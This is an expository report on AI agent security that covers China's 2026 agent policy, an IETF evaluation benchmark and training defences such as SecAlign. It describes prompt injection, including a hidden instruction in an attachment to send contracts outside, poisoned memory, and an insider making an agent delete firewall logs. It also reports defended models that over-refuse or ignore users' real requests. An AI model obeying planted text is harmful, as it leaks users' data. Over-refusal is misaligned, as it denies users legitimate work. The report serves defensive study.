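# Built-in security of AI agents and the risks that come from how they are deployed

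## What an AI agent is and the two kinds of security question it raises

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools, keep memory and act on other systems. The model itself only takes in and produces text, and the software turns some of its output into actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying an invoice. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them.

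An AI agent's security depends partly on how its makers train the model, design the software and choose the default settings, and partly on what people later connect the agent to and ask it to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom address the second part in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access.

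### One email, from request to reply

Suppose a purchasing manager tells her mail agent to answer the supplier who wrote this morning and to confirm the delivery date in the attached file.

The application records her request and then assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. According to Google's *Focus on Agents*, the prompt combines system instructions that set out what the agent may do, the user's query, and context such as stored memory or outside information.

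The model can only produce text, so to search a mailbox it writes a short structured request that names the mail search tool and fills in the details. The surrounding software carries out the search using a credential, a secret key or token that proves to the mail server that the request comes from an authorised account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations store badly, share between several agents or never change, and that a thief can then act under the agent's identity without having to trick the model.

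The search result goes back to the model as new text. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a cycle in which the model picks an action, a tool performs it, and the output returns as input for the next decision. On the second turn, the model requests the attachment, and its text also goes into the prompt. On the third, it might check the date against the manager's calendar. Then it writes a reply and calls the tool that sends mail, and the application shows her a confirmation.

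The software may also save a note to memory, for instance that this supplier delivers on Thursdays, and include it in prompts weeks later. A false note planted today can therefore distort a later task unrelated to today's email.

By the end, the prompt contains the developer's instructions, the manager's request, the supplier's message and the words of whoever made the attachment. The email and the attachment are untrusted content, meaning text or images that the agent reads but that neither its user nor the organisation running it wrote or checked. IETF's *Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an individual's draft and not an adopted standard, lists retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents among the inputs that need testing. It also lists the agent's own memory and earlier outputs, where text from a stranger's email can later look like the agent's own note.

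### Why orders and reading matter share one stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that the model receives the system instructions, the user's request, retrieved pages and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which mark each part as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The tags are meant to establish an order of authority, in which the model may use tool output as information but must never follow it as instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) simplifies this arrangement to a single input containing a trusted prompt and untrusted data.

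The model treats the tags as only more text to take into account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever arrives in the form as a value and never as a command. Phone networks once had a similar weakness, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). They carried control signals on the same line as the voice, until a redesign in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel and callers could no longer manipulate the network by whistling into the handset. Current language models have no separate channel for instructions, so David C thinks that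 prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in untrusted content so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) showed early on that this worked against real products, including Bing's chat system. In the purchasing example, the attached file might contain an instruction in white type to send the last ten contracts to an outside address. The attacker needs no account and no contact with the agent, only a file that someone's agent will open.

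Ye and colleagues tried to measure how badly models confuse the two kinds of text. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to recognise which tag a passage carried. Since the words were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then applied them to a conversation in which style and tag disagreed. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% even when the researchers tagged everything as the user's words, so style overrode the tag. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the attack worked 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

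That conversation ran on a single open-weight model, though the paper reports the same pattern in others. Outsiders cannot probe the internals of closed commercial models this way, so the evidence for those comes from how they behave under attack. The finding also seems to give slightly more reason for hope than David C does, because if the fault lies in how present models represent the source of a text, better training might repair some of it. Two lines of defence address this fault: training a model to rank the instructions it receives, and CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions.

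### Security, safety and the words for measuring them

Security means protection against an adversary, while safety means protection against harm of any origin, including accidents. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and treats security failures as one route to safety harms. If the purchasing agent forwards contracts because an attacker hid a line in a file, its security has failed. If it sends private figures to the wrong person called Mike, which is Google's example of an accident caused by ambiguity, the figures leak even though nobody attacked the agent.

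Official usage is looser. NIST counts misbehaviour by an uncompromised model as a security risk when it threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This makes practical sense because attackers and mistakes can cause damage through the same access, so limiting that access helps against both.

Ghosh and colleagues define a threat as an adversary's goal and a vulnerability as a weakness that helps the adversary reach it. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, given the context and the controls in place. Under this definition, any statement of an agent's risk has to specify where the agent runs.

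Researchers usually report a narrower quantity, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. This rate depends on both the agent and the attacks. When Ye and colleagues set an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command, ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. A different attack of their own succeeded 56 to 70% of the time. Testing only the ordinary attacks would have made most of those models look nearly immune. A low success rate against a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence about an opponent who can try again, so it is important to test with adaptive attacks, which are built and revised against the particular defence under test.

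Three kinds of restriction come up constantly in work on agents:

- **Least privilege** is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. The purchasing agent needs one supplier's thread and one calendar, and has no use for the finance director's inbox.
- A **sandbox** is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) relays an argument from the developer Anthropic that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network, since a hijacked agent can use whichever is open to escape the limit on the other.
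- A **permission prompt** is a request that a person approve an action before the agent takes it. Google recommends one for any action that changes a user's data or acts on the user's behalf. It works only as long as the person reads what she approves.

These ideas all predate AI. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among those who answered NIST's notice that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Under least privilege, for example, an administrator can set an ordinary program's permissions once, because the program does the same job every day. An agent may answer a supplier and then reorganise a folder, so the Singapore AI Safety Institute wants an agent's permissions to follow its current task.

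### The same agent in two deployments

All this leaves two separate things to find out about any agent: what protections it carries with it, and what risks its use creates.

An inherent security capability, or "built-in security", is a protection that comes with the agent before deployment, whether in the model's training, the system's design or the product's defaults. An application-derived risk comes from the deployment context, which is the data, permissions, tools, users, other software and purpose that surround an agent in use, so inspecting the agent alone will not reveal it. The developer makes the model or agent, and the deployer puts it to use and decides what it may access. One company can be both. China's 2026 policy on agents names both kinds of security question. Its definition of agents is close to the one above, describing them as systems with autonomous perception, memory,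 decision-making, interaction and execution, in the translation by the newsletter Sinocism.

Take one agent, with the same model, software and training throughout, and deploy it twice.

A news service first uses the agent to summarise public web pages. Its only tool fetches public pages, and it has no memory, credentials or private data. Somebody plants a hidden instruction in a page, and the agent obeys it and produces a false or slanted summary. The summary can do harm if a reader acts on it, but the agent has no secrets to reveal and no way to write to anyone.

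A company then connects the same agent to its staff mailboxes and lets it send email. The same hidden instruction arrives in a message. If the agent obeys now, it can send contracts to outsiders in the company's name. David C advises assuming that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a trusted program that someone with less access manipulates into acting on their behalf.

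An agent's built-in protection only partly determines the risk of deploying it. Suppose each attack has a 2% chance of succeeding in either deployment. If attackers make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and an attacker who learns from failures will do better. For the news service, a 2% success rate means about two bad summaries per hundred poisoned pages, but for the company a single success may be disastrous.

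The deployer can change that outcome without modifying the model. The company could let the agent draft replies and have a person send them, or limit each task to a single thread. David C relays a stricter rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let a stranger do. The rule is attractive, but an assistant that loses access to the mailbox whenever it opens outside mail cannot do much of what people buy it for.

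The attacker can also be someone inside the company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an update agent with broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions let it delete the logs even when the person asking is outside the privileged IT group. The hostile instruction comes from the user, so even an agent that perfectly separated instructions from the content it reads would have deleted the logs.

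The two kinds of question overlap because the way an agent is deployed can change how often attacks succeed. More tools, for example, give an attacker more ways to succeed. In its notice, NIST asks how much the effectiveness of controls varies with tool use, deployment method and use case. A developer's test result applies to a new setting only to the extent that the setting resembles the test.

### Three meanings of "inherent"

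People who call a protection inherent may mean that a developer trained it into the model, designed it into the system, or shipped it as a default setting. These three kinds of protection differ most in what has to happen for them to be lost.

A trained protection is a tendency of the model, such as ignoring commands in web pages. It is present wherever the model is deployed, and a deployer cannot normally turn it off through a setting. It also does not work every time, as the success rates above show.

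A designed protection is built into the software around the model. A check in the mail software that blocks every message to an outside address works whatever text the model produces, which is why David C puts more weight on such safeguards. The protection is lost if a deployer builds different software around the same model. Su and colleagues go much further, arguing that security must become "a native property of the agent's architecture", with the agent itself anticipating failures and checking its plans before it acts. They propose this for future agents, and still ask for containment while the agent runs. Ghosh and colleagues doubt that the agent's own properties can be enough, because they think safety and security also emerge from how models, tools and data interact in a particular environment.

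A default is the weakest of the three, though it is often the most useful on the first day. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the company's coding agent Codex starts with network access off and can edit files only in the active workspace. Those limits protect a user who has never thought about security, until someone changes the settings. Since "inherently secure" could refer to any of the three, this report specifies which sense applies in each case below.

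## China's 2026 policy on agents, which names both kinds

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Opinions deal separately with an agent's built-in security and the risks that come from its use, and put the supply chain between the two.

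China's authorities are writing security policy for AI agents while also promoting their widespread use. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a newsletter article, includes a full English translation of the policy. Half of the policy's 38 items describe uses that the authorities hope to promote, from factory scheduling to court paperwork. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that the State Council, China's cabinet, wants adoption of smart devices, agents and similar products to pass 70% by 2027. The official also said that agents' high autonomy and permissions had already led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

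### What items 6 to 11 cover

Three of the items sort risks by where they come from:

- **Item 8, intrinsic security capabilities**, calls for research on data security, personal information, cryptography, attack detection, permission management and behavioural controls. The dangers it lists are data poisoning (where an attacker corrupts the data an agent learns from or consults), privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms, system vulnerabilities and loss of control over the agent's operation. It also proposes research on security testing and an evaluation system for agents.
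- **Item 9, supply chain security**, calls for standards that run from development to maintenance, and for closer management of model access, calls to other software and extension tools. It suggests that companies share information and early warnings about supply chain problems. Extension tools matter because strangers may have written them, as with the add-ons for the personal agent OpenClaw.
- **Item 10, application-derived risks**, calls for routine monitoring, early warning and intervention, with people and software together reviewing and blocking actions, so that failures do not become systemic. It also aims to stop people from using agents for automated attacks, privacy violations, false information, online fraud and other crimes.

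Item 6 distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over its autonomous actions, and the agent must stay within what they have authorised.

The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which class. Geopolitechs lists some that product makers will have to classify, such as paying a bill, deleting files, emailing customers or approving a loan. It is also unclear how a user can have the final say over something the agent does alone. The user could undo a calendar entry afterwards, but would have to approve an email to a supplier before the agent sends it, which turns the autonomous decision back into an authorised one.

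Item 7 calls for rules and guardrails inside the agent to keep its behaviour lawful. It also suggests making an agent's actions traceable in important settings by using blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed. The authorities present this as a way to prevent major harm, but a reliable record mostly helps people work out afterwards what happened. It may also deter an insider who knows that investigators will read it.

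Item 11 bases the level of oversight on where an agent works and what it could affect. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide which uses to permit, and can require testing, recalls and filing (registering a product with the authorities). In lower-risk fields, companies assess themselves and report information, while platforms and industry bodies set rules. Geopolitechs expects market entry to cost more in riskier settings, with makers of medical or financial agents needing test documents and outside evaluations as well as a capable model.

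The Opinions give daily entertainment and office work as examples of lower-risk fields. A purchasing agent that can read a company's contracts does office work, so it would get the lighter treatment if regulators considered only its field. They could still treat it as higher-risk because item 11 also mentions potential impact, but the Opinions give no threshold for when impact should raise the risk level.

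### Legal force

The Opinions are a policy document and do not seem to bind companies directly. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a Chinese legal commentary, describes them this way but treats them as a sign of where regulators are heading. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), carried on the Chinese government's website, calls them "implementation guidelines". Neither this notice nor the translated text gives an effective date, and the Opinions set no fines. Many items ask officials and companies to study, explore or encourage something. Item 11 mentions filing and recalls but refers to existing laws, regulations and standards, so a company's duty to file would come from those.

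The Opinions are separate from China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that large companies were changing their products in response to those rules. The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, also treats the two sets of measures as separate developments.

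Binding rules for agents may follow. Item 3 supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, writes in his 法治网 column *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) that a national plan for digital development later in the year called for better assessment and filing of agents.

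Industry has moved faster on voluntary guidance. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) describes a guide that Xinhua's website, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and others published in June. The guide grades assistant agents from L1, which meets basic compliance requirements, to L5, which should withstand advanced and persistent attackers. Buyers are supposed to choose a level that suits the risk of their setting. The guide also sets requirements for particular sectors. In finance, a person must review every operation that moves money, and in medicine, an agent's advice cannot replace a licensed doctor's.

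This fits the distinction between the two kinds of security quite well, because it starts with a rating of the agent and then covers where the agent will work. But the article is not an independent assessment, since Xinhua helped write the guide and the article promotes Xinhua's own news archive as a trusted source of knowledge for agents.

*智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-regulation pact in November on trust and connections between agents. Items 11 and 13 of the Opinions had encouraged such agreements. A pact like this can set shared technical rules sooner than a law could, but the companies that sign it also have to enforce it.

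### Earlier versions of the distinction

The vocabulary is older than the Opinions. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. It divided AI risks into inherent risks, which come from models, data and AI systems themselves, and application risks, which come from their use. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added derivative risks, which cover wider effects on society and ethics.

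The Opinions reuse these words with somewhat different meanings. The Framework's inherent risks are weaknesses inside the technology, whereas item 8 is about capabilities, meaning protections inside it. Item 10 has a name close to the Framework's derivative group, but the fraud and automated attacks it lists fit better in the application group. Version 1.0 of the Framework counted the supply chain among the inherent risks, while the Opinions give it its own item. This is probably sensible for agents, because an add-on can come with the product or a user can install it years later.

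Some Chinese specialists divide the subject differently. *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), an Economic Daily (经济日报) report on an internet security conference, quotes Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, who calls loss of control over an agent's decisions an inherent risk. He argues that once an agent can decide for itself, a small error or disturbance may lead it to act unexpectedly, so security has to deal with bad decisions as well as technical faults. He also asks for clear boundaries between the responsibilities of agents' developers, deployers and operators.

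At the same conference, Zhao Chunjiang of the Chinese Academy of Engineering divided the risks of AI systems into four layers: data, model, application and an underlying base. He thinks each layer needs its own measures. The data, model and base layers would mostly fall under item 8, so his scheme helps an engineer find which part to repair. It is less useful for deciding whether the developer or the deployer should repair it, because a company's own files can poison an agent as easily as the developer's training data can.

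### Where the Opinions draw the line

Permission management is the hardest part of item 8 to classify, because a developer builds the means of limiting an agent, such as a setting that confines it to one email thread, but the deployer decides whether to use it. Item 8 calls for research on the technology, so the authorities probably want agents to come with better controls. That leaves open who should make sure the controls are set well. Item 6 does not settle this, because an agent that stays within its authorisation can still do great damage if the authorisation is broad. For example, the update agent that deleted the firewall logs for an insider had permission to delete them.

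The authorities may have been thinking of a different kind of product. The official from the Cyberspace Administration of China gave phone assistants, device managers and cloud agents as examples, and described high permissions as a characteristic of agents, along with autonomy. When a phone maker ships an assistant that can already open other apps and read messages, one company has both built the agent and chosen its access, so it makes sense to treat the permissions as part of the product. That approach works less well for an agent that a business buys and connects to its own mailboxes.

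Users can also remove a developer's protections. Zhao Jingwu says some users crack a provider's restrictions to get more functions, which he calls breaking an agent's armour. The provider then finds it hard to manage the risk on the user's device. He adds that some harm starts with users who grant permissions carelessly, or with outsiders who plant malicious content in pages that agents collect. He therefore thinks the law should stop assuming that developers and service providers always have the most control, and should look at who could actually control the risk in each case.

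Item 10 is narrower than its title and mostly covers people who use agents to commit crimes and failures that spread between systems. Neither fits the case of the purchasing agent that reads a hidden line in a supplier's attachment and sends contracts to a stranger. That incident fits item 8, which covers attack detection and privacy leaks. The risk is also application-derived in the sense used here, because it depends on the access the company chose to give the agent.

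Item 8 mostly covers the effects of attacks and faults on agents, and item 10 mostly covers how people use them. This split is reasonable for a regulator, which needs to pursue criminals and get weak products fixed. But no item specifically addresses an honest company that gives an agent too much access. The deployment standards proposed in item 9 come closest, and China also has separate guidelines for organisations that deploy agents.

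Geopolitechs describes a related disagreement about how much deployment limits can achieve. Many American experts worry that agents could get around limits on their resources and acquire more. Many Chinese experts reply that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down.

The reply is strongest against scenarios in which an agent must obtain money or computers before it can do harm, and weaker against harm it can do with the access it already has. A cap also helps only if somebody sets it low enough. Zhao Zhiguo's description of loss of control as an inherent risk suggests that not all Chinese specialists are confident in outside limits.

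### China Mobile's benchmark

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower idea of what is intrinsic than the Opinions do. Two months after the Opinions, four employees of the telecoms company China Mobile submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is the same Internet-Draft that lists an agent's own memory among the inputs to test. The draft is a work in progress that the IETF has not adopted, and it expires on 6 January 2027.

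The benchmark has 55 metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Model-native security | 10 | The language model itself |
| Interaction security | 14 | Hostile inputs, tool calls and approval of risky actions |
| Operational security | 9 | Long tasks, shutdown, sandboxes and groups of agents |
| Basic security | 22 | Credentials, stored memory, plug-ins, logs and infrastructure |

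Every metric is a pass rate, which is the number of test cases the agent passes divided by the total. A response that comes too late counts as a failure.

Han and colleagues define the model-native dimension as the intrinsic security of the model's algorithms and exclude application engineering from it. Chen's slides for an IETF meeting, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, label this dimension "Foundation Model". The benchmark puts permission controls, which the Opinions count as intrinsic, in the other three dimensions. "Intrinsic" in the benchmark therefore means roughly what a developer has trained into the model, while in item 8 it also covers the design of the software around the model.

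One model-native metric tests whether a model still follows a safety rule when testers put it at the beginning, middle or end of a very long text. Suppose they run 40 cases for each position, and the model passes 38 with the rule at the beginning, 27 with it in the middle and 37 with it at the end. The model has passed 102 of 120 cases, or 85%, but under 68% of those with the rule in the middle. The test requires no mailbox or company data, so a deployer can use the result before deciding what to connect to the model.

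One operational metric is the pass rate on tests of the agent's permissions. Testers give the agent read-only access and then try to make it change or delete things. They also trigger high-risk operations to see whether the agent asks a person for confirmation and whether each approval expires after one use. If the agent handles 45 of 60 such cases correctly, its pass rate is 75%.

This second result depends on the software around the model and on the read-only limit that the testers chose. If a company allows the same agent to delete files, deleting them is authorised, and this part of the test would not count it as a failure. A perfect score is good evidence that the agent stays within its limits, but a company can still set the wrong limits.

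Three of the interaction metrics offer a possible way to put item 6 into practice. For low-risk operations, a user can approve a whole batch, and the approval lapses when the session ends. For medium-risk operations, the agent must ask each time. For high-risk operations, such as large transfers or bulk deletions, it must stop and hand control to a person. The benchmark checks whether the agent's risk labels match preset rules, so someone still has to set the risk level of each operation.

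Evaluators take a weighted average of the metrics in each dimension, then a weighted average of the four dimensions to get an overall score out of 100. A score of 80 or more means low risk, 60 to 80 medium risk and below 60 high risk. Evaluators can adjust the weights to the type of agent, the business setting and industry rules, which is how the deployment context affects the score.

The weights can change which range an agent falls into. Suppose an agent scores 90 on model-native security, 85 on interaction, 60 on operation and 70 on basic security. With equal weights, its total is about 76, which is in the medium range. If an evaluator instead weights the four dimensions at 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the total rises to 83.5, which is in the low range.

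An average can also hide a serious fault. If all weights were equal, an agent that failed every test of key and credential storage but passed everything else would lose only about 1.1 points. Han and colleagues partly guard against this by excluding agents with any medium-risk or high-risk defect from the low-risk level, but they do not explain how to grade an agent whose score and defects indicate different levels. They warn that people may mistake a high score for absolute security or apply one version's score to a whole product line, and they ask evaluators to publish the test environment and its limits along with the score.

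The boundary between the model and the software around it is also not entirely clear. The model-native metric for invented facts includes a check that the agent intercepts calls to nonexistent tools, which ordinary software around the model could do. Defence against indirect prompt injection falls under interaction security, but if Ye and colleagues are right about role confusion, a developer might raise that score only by training the model better.

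## Training a model to rank the instructions it receives

When a supplier's attachment contains an instruction, a well-trained model should read it without carrying it out. Since at least 2024, developers have tried to do this by training models to rank the instructions they receive. The protection is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Ignoring a planted order is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. Refusal matters more in the spying campaign run with Claude Code. A model can refuse a malicious user and stop there, but a mail agent that finds a hidden order in an attachment has to ignore it and still finish the manager's task, using the legitimate parts of the same attachment.

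### Ranks and conflicting instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine. Its remedy, developed at OpenAI, was to rank messages by type, with the system message first, followed by the user's message, the model's earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs such as search results. OpenAI has since added a rank for application developers between the system and the user.

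The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the ones above it. If a developer sets up a car sales bot and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should. If the customer tells it to sell a car for one dollar, the bot should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

The researchers made training examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

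To prepare the model for hostile web pages, a second model was trained to insert instructions into search results and rewarded whenever it confused the first. The first model was then trained to give the same answer it had given without the inserted instructions.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now long out of date. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on attacks they had deliberately left out of training, including injections through tools other than a browser. Describing the ranks in the system message without this training worked much less well. The training also made the model somewhat too cautious. On two tests of harmless requests that resembled attacks, it refused or ignored more of them than before.

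### What the model is rewarded for

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a later OpenAI method and define the desired behaviour exactly. The model starts with every possible response and goes down the ranks, keeping only the responses that satisfy each message. If a message would leave no acceptable response, the model skips that message. In symbols:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

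Here Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, and Bᵢ is the set of responses still allowed after the model has processed that rank.

Taken literally, this rule would let a web page add any request that nobody ranked above it had ruled out. One insertion the attacking model found in the 2024 work was a polite request to include a link to a certain website, which is unlikely to contradict anything a user has said. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by training their model to ignore every instruction that arrived through browsing or tools.

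Each training task in IH-Challenge has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks the response. The instruction might be to answer in a certain format or never to reveal a PIN. An attacking model writes a message for the slot, tests it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training earns a reward if its response passes the check.

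The program checks only the high-ranking instruction, so the attacker cannot change what counts as a correct response. The tasks are easy, so a failure usually means the model obeyed the wrong party. Some tasks contain a password that the system message describes as not confidential. A model that has learned to refuse whenever it sees the word "password" fails those tasks.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed about 12% of the time. The model also got worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, but they might matter to a company selling a chat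 product.

Other researchers are extending the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious than those near the bottom. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds examples from pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce the right and wrong responses automatically.

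All of these methods depend on the software around the model to label each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to respect ranks gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. If the purchasing agent's software saves a line from a stranger's email as a memory note and later loads the note into the system message, the training makes the mistake worse.

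### SecAlign's training objective

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) uses only two ranks, trusted instructions and untrusted data. An earlier defence, StruQ, trained models to make the right answer to an attacked prompt more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that this is too weak, because a language model has so many possible outputs that making one more likely does little to make another less likely. SecAlign therefore also trains the model to make the answer the attacker wants less likely.

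The training examples come from an ordinary public collection of instructions and answers. Suppose one entry is a request for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and another is the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" The researchers paste the dinosaur question into the data of the first entry. The function is the good answer, and the reply about dinosaurs is the bad one. Both answers are already in the collection, so nobody has to write attacks or judge responses by hand.

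SecAlign trains on these examples with direct preference optimisation, a standard way of teaching a model to prefer one response to another. It minimises this quantity:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

- x is the input, including the planted instruction.
- y⁺ is the good answer, which responds to the real instruction, and y⁻ is the bad answer, which responds to the planted one.
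- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β is a constant, set to 0.1, that scales the difference between the two logarithms.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- L is the loss, which training tries to make small.

When training starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then lowers the logarithm of the bad answer's probability by 20 and leaves the good answer's probability unchanged, the bracket is 20, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss falls to about 0.13. The comparison with the frozen copy also makes the model less likely to change so much that it loses its other abilities.

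Chen and colleagues tested the result with attacks optimised by computer against each defended model. The strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time on undefended Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on undefended Llama3-8B-Instruct. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on breaking such defences, also describes SecAlign as stopping almost all injections from one well-known optimisation method.

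However, the test covered only 208 text tasks without tools, and the attacker's only goal was to make the model begin its reply with a particular word. The results support the training principle but do not show that an agent with access to a mailbox would be safe.

### Meta-SecAlign and the agent that ignored its user

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that applying SecAlign to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, made it much worse at completing tasks when nobody was attacking it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks that require tools, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

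One cause was that SecAlign always put the planted instructions at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the user's request often comes after the system message, and the model ignored that request too. When a user asked one such model to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply. An agent like this would score very well on a test that measured only how often attacks succeed.

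The researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. They also replaced the old collection's answers with ones the model itself had produced before the training, so that it would not learn another model's style. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the undefended version did. They cannot fully explain this gain, and it did not appear in the other models they tested.

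The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another benchmark of agents with tools. In the one-word test, an attack that used the model's own weights to optimise its text succeeded 98.1% of the time on the undefended model, 53.8% on SecAlign and 47.1% on Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker with access to the weights unrealistically strong, which is true for a model behind a company's interface but not for Meta-SecAlign, whose weights they released for anyone to download.

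Their comparison with commercial models shows how much an attack's success rate depends on the test. GPT-5 followed injected instructions 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo and 52.6% on SEP, a set of general text tasks with unrelated instructions planted in them. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. Part of the gap arises because SEP counts an attack as successful if any of six techniques works. Both models are now old, but deployers have the same reason to check which test produced a newer model's score.

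Deployers usually cannot turn off a trained protection through a setting, but with Meta-SecAlign they can. Its defence sits in a small set of additional weights whose effect the deployer can scale. At zero, the model behaves like the undefended version, and higher values make it more resistant but slightly less useful.

### Training against attackers that learn

In classic adversarial training, the developer looks for the worst attack on the current model, trains the model to withstand it, and repeats. SecAlign skips the search and uses simple attacks the researchers prepare in advance, because one of the optimisers they tested needs over half an hour for each example. Several projects in 2026 returned to searching for attacks during training.

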